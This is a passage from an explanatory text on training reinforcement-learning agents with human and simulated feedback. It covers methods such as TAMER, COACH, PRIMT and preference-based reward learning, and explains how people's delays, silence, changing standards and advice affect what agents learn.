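To simulate errors, the researchers added random amounts to the returns or rewards before generating most kinds of feedback. This noise reverses a comparison mainly when two clips are nearly equal, so the method may understate misclicks and misunderstandings. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded states and actions. As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. The agents often still performed surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from exaggerating tiny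 differences.

A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with learned rewards that correlated weakly with the true one, while in Ant the correlation was high and the agents did poorly. A study that reports only a reward model's accuracy therefore omits the more important result, which is how well agents perform when trained with that model.

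Joint training had mixed results. The researchers averaged the outputs of all six reward models, or gave more weight to the models with lower uncertainty. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average of the single kinds. A smaller preliminary test in HalfCheetah suggests one reason. Every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, but corrections, the weakest type in that test, worsened the combinations that included them.

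### Foundation models as teachers

The simulated teachers described so far need a reward function or a good policy, which a designer facing a new task usually lacks. Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, can instead judge behaviour from a short task description. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of robot clips in two ways. A language model receives each clip as a series of numbers, which shows how the movement unfolds, and a vision-language model receives selected frames, which show where things are.

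Each model judges a pair of clips several times, with the clips in varying order, and the majority answer becomes its judgment. The model's confidence score is the average of the confidence it reports and the share of votes that agreed. A set of weighted rules then merges the two models' answers. If they agree and at least one model is confident, the program accepts the answer. If they conflict, it favours the vision-language model when the clips look very different, and the language model when the clips differ more in how jerkily the robot moves. If neither model is confident, it records no preference.

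PRIMT also creates clips. Before training, the language model writes code that generates 200 attempts at the task. Without these, the first comparisons would all be between equally aimless movements. During training, the language model makes preferred clips worse through small edits, such as adding a hesitation before grasping a cube. The rest of the clip stays almost the same, which helps the reward model with credit assignment.

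In two movement tasks and six robot-arm tasks, PRIMT beat the other methods that used foundation models as teachers. It came close to a perfect scripted teacher and did better on two tasks, possibly because the scripted teacher's agents did not have the extra clips. In a harder task with two arms, its final success rate was 64 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the scripted teacher and 33 per cent for a method that used only images. On a real arm, PRIMT lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier method.

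The model fees were about $80 to $124 per task. Wang and colleagues estimate, from typical rates for online work, that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000. They report performance within 3 per cent of human feedback, but the "human" results come from the scripted teacher's labels rather than from people's.

A simulated teacher doesn't bring any particular person's wishes into the training. GPT-4o can recognise a door opening, but it has no information about how far a particular owner wants the arm to stay from a bottle. The experiment also can't measure a teacher's effort or capture an involuntary wince. The "multimodal" feedback in PRIMT comes from text and images given to the models, rather than from several human channels. Whether synthetic feedback can replace human feedback is also a question for chatbots. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports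 that synthetic preferences perform comparably to human ones in academic work, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### When people replace the program

For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to label moves in recorded Pac-Man games, and set C to 0.7. A program labelled the same moves. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413, in the same order. The program labelled as bad any move that differed from its own winning strategy, whereas people could approve of several ways to win. The penalties in the 2013 experiment had removed this problem. However, the volunteers watched recordings rather than a learning agent.

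Human labels can also produce worse results than scripted ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with scripted and human comparisons on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted comparisons and 75.5 with human ones. The four robot-arm results barely changed, but the score on one walking-robot dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

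*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60 and 55 per cent of human labels contradicted the benchmark's reward in two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, whereas random labels would contradict it about half the time. Even the highest error rate used in a simulation may therefore be too low. People may have misjudged the clips or cared about something the benchmark ignores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), whose main experiments use only perfect simulated labels, raises the further possibility that labels pooled from a crowd mix several preferences that no single reward function can fit.

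Simulation sometimes predicts the result with a human teacher well. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), a person who advised on about 10 per cent of states brought the agent's total reward to 9,768 when the researchers set the uncertainty of the advice to zero. An agent advised by a program on every state reached 9,900, and one without advice reached 698. However, the human result comes from a single adviser.

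Replacing one simulated teacher with another can change which algorithm looks better. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) compares methods for choosing which chatbot answers to show a teacher. When GPT-4o mini replaced a reward model as the teacher, two of the methods switched positions relative to a simpler baseline. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), an AI assistant helps a simulated user with cooking tasks. The same assistant succeeded in time in 28.9 per cent of episodes when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, and in 2.2 per cent when Qwen3.8-27B did. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with learned user simulators, guards against such effects by testing the agents with several models as the user.

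### Delay, fatigue, changing standards and silence

Most simulated teachers respond at once, and the agent knows which behaviour the feedback refers to. Griffith and colleagues assumed that each label referred to the action just performed and left credit assignment to later work. People need time to respond, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment in which slightly changing the assumed delay greatly affected performance. An algorithm tuned on instant feedback could therefore easily attribute a person's feedback to the wrong action.

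A simulated teacher set to respond half the time keeps that rate throughout training, whereas people give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue is one explanation, but *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) offers another: people judge an action partly by how the agent behaved before. A teacher may call a mediocre move "good" when the agent is a beginner and "bad" once it has done better. Policy shaping would treat the two labels as a contradiction and cancel them out, even though the teacher meant both.

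Silence is random in the 2013 simulations, so it carries no information. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time, and agents learned better when the program counted silence as "good". This was true even when the researchers had told some volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". Treating silence as approval may therefore have helped regardless of what the volunteers meant.

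Some researchers have tried to make simulated teachers behave more like people. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives its simulated users adjustable accuracy, availability and knowledge. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also explores ratings based on expectations, because people tend to judge that way. The program takes the reward an expert would expect from the start of a clip onward and compares it with the reward the agent received during the clip plus what the expert would expect after it. In the movement tasks, the resulting scores were almost the same as those based on reward alone.

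Researchers can also fit a simulated teacher to human feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model scores two chatbot answers, and the program picks one at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities. This teacher can reproduce complicated preferences that nobody has written down as rules, but it doesn't simulate fatigue, and its mistakes still follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

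## Experiments with people pressing reward buttons

People teaching a live agent are less predictable than simulated teachers, whose feedback continues for as long as a researcher runs them and always means what the researcher chose. People praise the agent for things it has not done yet, change their standards, and stop giving feedback when they are satisfied. Researchers have designed several learning algorithms around such habits.

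### Cobot

In 2000, a program called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat and act by typing commands. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe five months of this training in *Cobot*. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, bringing up sport or politics, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted commands that people already used playfully with one another, treating a "hug" as weaker praise and a "spank" as weaker punishment.

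Any feedback that arrived before Cobot's next action counted towards the current one. This was a reasonable form of credit assignment because actions were minutes apart, but people may sometimes have meant to reward or punish answers from Cobot's older functions for responding to users, which did not learn.

Cobot learned separate preferences for each user and combined those of everyone present, so that a few keen trainers could not decide its behaviour for the whole community. It took 63,123 actions and received feedback 3,171 times, about once for every 20 actions. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one, called User M, gave it 594 times. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with a probability of 99 per cent. For most of the others, it had too little feedback to learn much, and its choices stayed close to random.

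Average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues suggest instead that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that they stopped giving feedback when Cobot behaved as they wished. User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. This is a problem for a program that treats praise as reward, because an action that no longer earns praise gradually loses its value.

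### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot learned by Q-learning and chose among two to seven actions in each of about 10,000 states. A serious mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty.

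Participants used a mouse to send Sophie a reward anywhere from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The program recorded these clicks but treated every reward the same way. The researchers told participants that they could give Sophie feedback but could not tell her what to do. Only one person failed to teach her the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions.

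Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything useful with it. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object she had last used. In interviews, many said they had been trying to show her what to use next.

Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" for information about future actions and "feedback" for information about past ones. Q-learning cannot distinguish the two when both arrive as reward. Suppose Sophie has just put the bowl down, and the person gives the bowl a reward to mean "pick that up again". The program credits the reward to putting the bowl down. If that action had a value of 0 and no later reward was expected, a full reward would raise its value to 0.3 at the learning rate used in the experiment. Sophie would then be more likely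 to put the bowl down next time, and the person might well respond with another reward.

Participants also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing little right, so her improvement cannot fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because she did not visibly react to it.

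### Accepting guidance, looking at objects and undoing mistakes

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, then changed Sophie to suit the way people had taught her. In one version, players could right-click on an object to direct her attention to it, and she would choose at random among the actions that involved it. The click affected only exploration, so a mistaken click did not directly change any stored value. When non-experts could guide Sophie this way, she learned in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often and reached her first success sooner.

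Guidance is most useful when the agent has little basis for choosing. In another version, Sophie looked at objects before acting so that players could see when this was the case. The program found all the actions whose estimated values were close to the highest, and Sophie turned towards the object of each for one second. Players could tell from the number of glances whether one action was clearly ahead or several had similar values.

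More than 75 people played online. Thomaz compared players who had only the guidance channel with players who also saw Sophie look at objects. Players who saw the glances gave 48 per cent of their guidance when Sophie had three or more good options, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. They gave 79 per cent when she had three or fewer, compared with 85 per cent. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both include moments with exactly three options.) Players who saw the glances therefore timed their help better, but the glances may not be the only reason. Each glance took a second, so players also had more time to respond when Sophie had many options. In the other version, she always waited for the same time.

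A third change gave punishment an immediate, visible effect. After a clearly negative reward, Sophie lowered the value of her last action as usual and then reversed it if she could, for example by putting down what she had just picked up. In an online experiment with 97 players, this reduced the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4 and the number of actions before the first success from 209 to 165. The total number of actions fell by 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Treating negative reward as a request to go back makes sense in a kitchen where most actions are reversible, but it would not help after an irreversible action, such as a robot arm breaking a bottle.

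### TAMER and the delay before a press

The Sophie experiments kept Q-learning and added to it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave button presses a different role in their TAMER method. The agent does not add up future rewards at all. It learns a model of the person's feedback, Ĥ(s,a), and chooses whatever action the model rates most highly:

1. The model predicts the feedback for each action available in the current state.
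2. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the person presses a button, the program divides the credit for the press among recent actions.
4. The program compares the press with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
5. If the person does nothing, the model stays the same.

The agent needs no random exploration as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad. Each "bad" signal lowers the prediction for the action currently ranked highest, until another action has a higher prediction.

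For the third step, credit assignment, TAMER starts from a delay distribution, f(x), which describes how likely a person is to respond x seconds after the action they have in mind. The credit for an action is the probability that the delay falls within the period when that action was under way:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of action i to its start, measured in seconds before the press

For a fast task, Knox and Stone assumed that feedback was equally likely to come at any time from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the behavior it judged. Suppose a robot arm makes a new movement every 0.15 seconds and the person presses "bad" just as one movement ends. The previous movement lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press. It overlaps the 0.40-second window of possible delays by 0.10 seconds, so it receives 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 of the credit.

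The error is the difference between the press, h, and the credit-weighted prediction:

error = h − Σ cᵢĤ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

If all the predictions start at 0 and "bad" counts as −1, the error is −1. In the simplest model, which stores a separate number for each movement, each prediction changes by the step size times the error times the credit. With a step size of 0.2, this gives:

| Time before the press | Credit | Change in predicted feedback |
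|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 | −0.075 |

One press cannot show which of the three movements the person disliked, but over many presses the bad movement keeps getting blamed, while the movements around it vary and sometimes get praised.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. Nine people taught an agent to play Tetris. The agent acted less than once a second, and the program did not need to spread credit for a reward across several actions. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while one other method cleared about five and the rest almost none. TAMER's advantage was its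 quick start. Several of the other methods did far better in the end, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games.

The other task was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents that acted about every 0.15 seconds. For the first five attempts, their agents did better than two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. After that, the version tuned for longer training was about as good. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the better version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

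### Deep TAMER and a game of bowling

In the 2009 experiments, the researchers gave the agent a short list of features they had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that learned from the screen images of an Atari bowling game. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a simple model to learn from in a few minutes of feedback. The researchers therefore first used recordings of random play to train a neural network to compress the images into 100 numbers. Only a small second network, which took those 100 numbers as input, had to learn from the person's feedback.

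The program also reused old feedback. People pressed a button about once every 25 time steps, but the model updated itself from stored presses every 10 steps, as well as immediately after each new press. It minimised a separate error for each recent action:

loss = c[Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

The original TAMER fits the credit-weighted sum of its predictions to the button press, so it can attribute most of the negative feedback to one action and treat the others as neutral. Deep TAMER moves the prediction for each credited action towards the value of the press. Warnell and colleagues expected this to better reflect how people judge individual actions, but did not test it separately from their other changes.

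Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and an expert player's after 15. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER method learned nothing useful in the same time. Standard deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

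An agent can surpass its teacher because recognising a good throw is easier than making one. Bowling suits this kind of teaching well because each throw has a clear result within seconds. The trainers gave a judgement about once a second, while the standard methods had to learn from the game's infrequent scores. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game, partly because human training data is hard to collect.

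They compared two delay distributions, with nine trainers using one and eight using the other. Knox and Stone had suggested the first, which peaks at about a third of a second. The second spread credit evenly up to four seconds back, and it produced better agents. Trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The first distribution assigns less than 1 per cent of the credit to actions that far back, while the second assigns more than half. Delay therefore depends on how soon a person can see whether an action worked, as well as on human reaction time.

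### COACH and feedback that depends on past behaviour

TAMER assumes that a person would give the same action the same feedback whenever it occurred. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tests that assumption with a virtual dog. Participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and they rated every step from −50 to 50. The researchers told them the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright one took a detour, and a good one took the shortest permitted route.

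In the third round, every dog took the detour. Its first step received an average of +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Fatigue could not explain why the first group praised the same step that the other two punished.

The researchers suggest that people's feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

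A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a)

V(s) is the average value of the agent's actions in state s, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest route 3. If the dog almost always crosses the green squares, V is about 1 and the detour has an advantage of about +1. Once the dog almost always takes the shortest route, V is about 3 and the same detour has an advantage of about −1. An action's advantage also approaches zero as the agent comes to choose it every time, just as trainers often stop praising a behaviour the agent has learned.

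The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When a dog always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts harsher feedback for a dog that has got worse than for one that has stayed the same. On average, participants were harsher on the dog that had stayed the same, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they punished this "alright" dog for failing to improve.

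If feedback does behave like an advantage, an agent can use it directly. The policy should change in the direction that most increases the expected return, ρ:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)Q(s,a)

Here d(s) reflects how often the agent visits a state, and the second sum runs over its actions. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s,a) therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and A can take the place of Q. An agent that acts according to its policy follows this direction on average by using the same update as for a "bad" press that enters at the policy:

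w ← w + αf ∇ln π(a|s)

where f is the person's feedback. Many reinforcement-learning programs use the same update but estimate f with a second model, called the critic. In COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, the person takes the critic's place.

To deal with delay, COACH applies each press to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of the actions before that, called an eligibility trace:

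e ← λe + ∇ln π(a|s), followed by w ← w + αfe

In a test on a small wheeled robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, the program looked back six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For presses worth +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved with roughly every half-second further back. The trainer could also give +4, for which λ was 0.9999. The share then took nearly four minutes to halve, so the press rewarded almost everything the robot had recently done.

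With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole journey with +4. Afterwards, the robot could find the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons.

TAMER also tended to unlearn behavior that the trainer praised. For example, many quick presses might raise the predicted feedback for standing still to 5, while the prediction for moving forward is 3. If the robot then stands still and the trainer presses "good" once, TAMER treats that press as feedback of 1 and lowers the prediction for standing still from 5 towards 1. If it drops below 3, the praise makes the robot move forward instead. The researchers consistently produced this failure with the real robot.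 COACH avoids it because any positive press makes the action more likely.

This comparison favours COACH because the only trainer was one of its developers, who deliberately used the strategies it was designed for. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's feedback reflects the correct policy, the immediate reward or the advantage, even though advantage feedback motivated its design. They also proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three types of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to raw images from the three-dimensional game Minecraft.

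### What silence means

People leave many actions without feedback, and the algorithms handle this differently. TAMER ignores these actions, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have left. COACH also makes no change, as its theory requires when the agent has settled on a good action whose advantage is now close to zero. Q-learning with human reward treats missing feedback as a reward of 0, which can be lower than the agent expects after a run of praise.

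The method of Loftin and his colleagues, called SABL, instead uses silence as evidence. As *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* explains, the model includes adjustable estimates of how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Bayes' rule shows how such estimates give silence a meaning. Let p be the probability that an action was right before the person had a chance to respond. If the trainer stays silent after a fraction m₊ of right actions and m₋ of wrong ones, then

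P(right | silence) = p·m₊ / [p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋]

Suppose a trainer praises 70 per cent of right actions but punishes only 10 per cent of wrong ones. The trainer is then silent after 30 per cent of right actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally likely at first, silence lowers the probability that the action was right to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90), or 25 per cent. If the praise and punishment rates were swapped, silence would raise it to 75 per cent. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, silence carries no information.

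The calculation works only while the trainer's habits stay the same. If the first trainer becomes satisfied and praises only 10 per cent of right actions, silence no longer distinguishes right actions from wrong ones. A program still using the old estimates would treat each silence as evidence against the action, and two in a row would lower its estimate of the probability that the action was right from 50 to 10 per cent. The agent could then abandon a behaviour it had learned well because the trainer now rarely praised it. Re-estimating the trainer's habits during the session would reduce this risk, but the program would need enough explicit feedback to notice the change.

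### How feedback changes during training

Satisfaction appears to explain some of the decline in feedback. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could improve the agent further. Cobot's two dedicated trainers also gave less feedback once the agent matched their preferences. However, fatigue could also explain the decline in both cases. Teaching can be demanding, as the bowling trainers had to watch closely enough to press a button about once a second for 15 minutes.

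The Sophie study found the opposite trend. People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, participants said they came to realise their feedback was working, even though Sophie did not react to it at once. Her progress became visible mainly when she started a new attempt. The sessions were also short, and the researchers paid participants between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake afterwards, which gave them a reason to continue. Cobot's users, by contrast, were volunteers who could lose interest at any time over five months.

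The balance of praise and punishment varied between experiments. Sophie's teachers mostly praised her, while people who expected better from the virtual dog mostly punished it. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they chose a model that could keep adjusting to new feedback. These live experiments date from 2000 to 2017, and people who now use chatbots every day may expect different things from a learning agent.

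People also adapt to the learning algorithm. Many of Sophie's teachers began by attaching rewards to particular objects but did so less over the session. Several told the researchers that it did not seem to work, and they were right, because the program ignored which object they had clicked.

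## Experiments with people ranking, advising and correcting

Many of Sophie's teachers wanted to tell her what to do next, but she learned only from rewards. In other experiments, people could choose the better of two attempts, name the next action, or say how an action should change. These signals can carry more information than a button press, but people may need more time or skill to give them.

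### Choosing the better of two clips

Button feedback becomes very expensive when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its reward.
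2. The program took pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person. The person could prefer either clip, call them equal or say that they could not compare them. In the last case, the program discarded the pair.
3. The program adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

To fit the answers, the program added up the predicted rewards in each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability P of an answer to

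P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

This allowance for error limits the effect of a mistaken click. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a 99.9 per cent chance of winning, and the person clicks on the second by mistake. The allowance reduces the penalty for the wrong prediction, −ln P, from 6.9 to about 3.0, so training distorts the reward model less to fit that one click.

The program chose which pairs to show by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and looking for pairs on which they disagreed. If the models gave the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, the person's answer would show which model was closest. If all three gave it a 50 per cent chance, they would agree that the clips were about equally good, and the program would skip the pair.

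Most of the people who made the comparisons were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison. The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

In the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as those of a perfect simulated teacher to equally efficient, except in one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

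The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat a standard agent trained on the game's score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single training run, however, so small differences mean little.

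Comparisons can also teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. Demonstrating a backflip would have been difficult, since a person would have had to control the robot's joints throughout it.

Christiano and colleagues then used simulated answers to test parts of the method separately. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Continued feedback corrects such behaviour because the person sees what the agent has begun to do. Selecting which pairs to ask about helped less reliably, and in some tasks asking about the pairs with the most disagreement worked worse than asking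 about random pairs.

The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because they found that people were more consistent when comparing. They also found clips more useful than single frames. People needed some time just to understand what was happening, so a very short clip took almost as long to judge as a slightly longer one. The best length was therefore the shortest at which judging time began to rise in proportion to clip length.

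At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Human feedback had become cheap enough to use with the large neural networks of the time, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) soon combined comparisons with demonstrations. Developers later applied the same approach to language models, having people compare written answers instead of clips. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

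### Telling an agent where to go

Action advice can tell an agent what to do before it makes a mistake, whereas a person comparing clips has to wait for the agent to produce something worth preferring. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) compared spoken advice with spoken criticism in Radiation World, a game where an agent must find an injured person and take them to the exit without entering the radiation.

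The 24 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each trained two agents in random order. They could criticise or praise one agent in their own words, such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time". Software transcribed the speech and classified it as positive or negative, and the agent learned by policy shaping. The other agent accepted only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

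The advice agent treated each word as a push:

1. It moved in the named direction at once, whatever its own estimates favoured.
2. It continued that way for a set number of steps.
3. It stored the direction for the states it passed through and followed it whenever it returned to them.
4. If the person later gave different advice in one of those states, the new direction replaced the old one.
5. In states without advice, it learned by trial and error.

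To set how many steps the agent follows each instruction for, the designer multiplies the desired time between instructions by the number of steps the agent takes per second. If the agent takes two steps per second and the designer wants three seconds between instructions, the agent follows each one for six steps. Krening suggests starting with two to eight seconds between instructions.

Participants stopped when the agent behaved as they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue. They then rated the agent from 0 to 10 for frustration, intelligence, performance, speed of response and how clearly it used their input. They rated the advice agent significantly better on all five. They also spent less time training it, and it earned more reward and finished the task in fewer steps. Participants gave both agents statistically the same number of instructions, so the difference in frustration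 did not come from having to speak more.

*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) reports that one participant felt powerless to direct the critique agent's future actions, especially to stop it jumping into the radiation. Another did not understand how the agent would use their criticism. These complaints suggest that the problem was partly the content of the signal, since "bad" comes too late to prevent a mistake.

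However, the two agents differed in other ways. The advice agent obeyed immediately and kept going, while the critique agent only changed its estimate of which action was right. The speech software had to recognise only four words for the advice agent, but had to judge the tone of unrestricted sentences for the critique agent. Because the experiment compares two complete systems, it cannot show how much of the difference in results came from advice itself.

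A second experiment, also with 24 people, kept the content the same. Participants gave the same four instructions to four agents that learned by Q-learning:

- One followed each instruction for a single step.
- One followed it for five steps.
- One decided at random, over five steps, whether to follow it.
- One waited two seconds and then followed it for five steps.

Participants found the agent that obeyed for five steps the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The five-step agent also earned more reward than the random and delayed agents, in less time and with less input. So how an agent responds to the same kind of signal can change how frustrating it is to teach.

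The five-step rule had looked worse in simulation, where Krening first tested it with a program that gave advice on a random 20 per cent of steps. Agents that followed each piece of advice for five steps started well but ended up worse than agents that followed it for one, because they kept walking into walls. A person who saw this would give new advice, whereas the program corrected the agent only by chance. Krening points out that researchers who relied on the simulation might have discarded the five-step setting.

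Advice also let people choose how the agent did the task. In another simulation, "down" followed by "right" took the agent along the shortest route, next to the radiation, in 10 steps with a reward of 102. Four words of advice took it along a safer route in 12 steps with a reward of 100. An agent that only maximised reward would eventually abandon the safer route, but the advice agent kept to it because stored advice always overrode its own estimates. Mistaken advice therefore also stays in force until someone corrects it.

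### Why late advice may still be right

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately people taught. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each helped one agent with Mountain Car, where a car rocks between two hills to build up speed. Ten students could agree or disagree with the car's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten could tell the car to accelerate left or right on the next step, and the car always did so.

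Everyone first heard how to solve the task. At each step, they had half a second, which they could adjust, to press one of two keys or do nothing. Each person continued until they grew tired of helping or thought the car had learned.

Students who gave advice did so on more than twice as many steps as students who gave judgements, and were almost twice as accurate. Bignold and colleagues defined accuracy as agreement with the known best policy. The difference in accuracy was much too large to be chance, and the difference in the number of steps was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The advisers also responded to a larger share of the steps they saw, nearly twice that of the other group, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.11). The researchers counted it as significant because they had set the threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their results.

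The researchers did not measure frustration, but they asked participants whether they had spent too much or too little time with the agent, and most people in both groups were content. Advisers were more confident in their own accuracy and tended to think the car followed them better, though that difference was also weak.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that the judgements were so inaccurate, even though everyone knew the solution, because they arrived late. In Mountain Car, the right direction usually stays the same for many steps, so the advice "accelerate right" is probably still correct if it arrives a step late. But a late "good" is applied to a later action, which an untrained agent may have chosen almost at random.

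A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the car chooses at random among its three actions, accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting, and only one of them is best. A person judges every action correctly, but each judgement arrives one step late. It will be right if both actions were best or neither was:

(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9 ≈ 56 per cent

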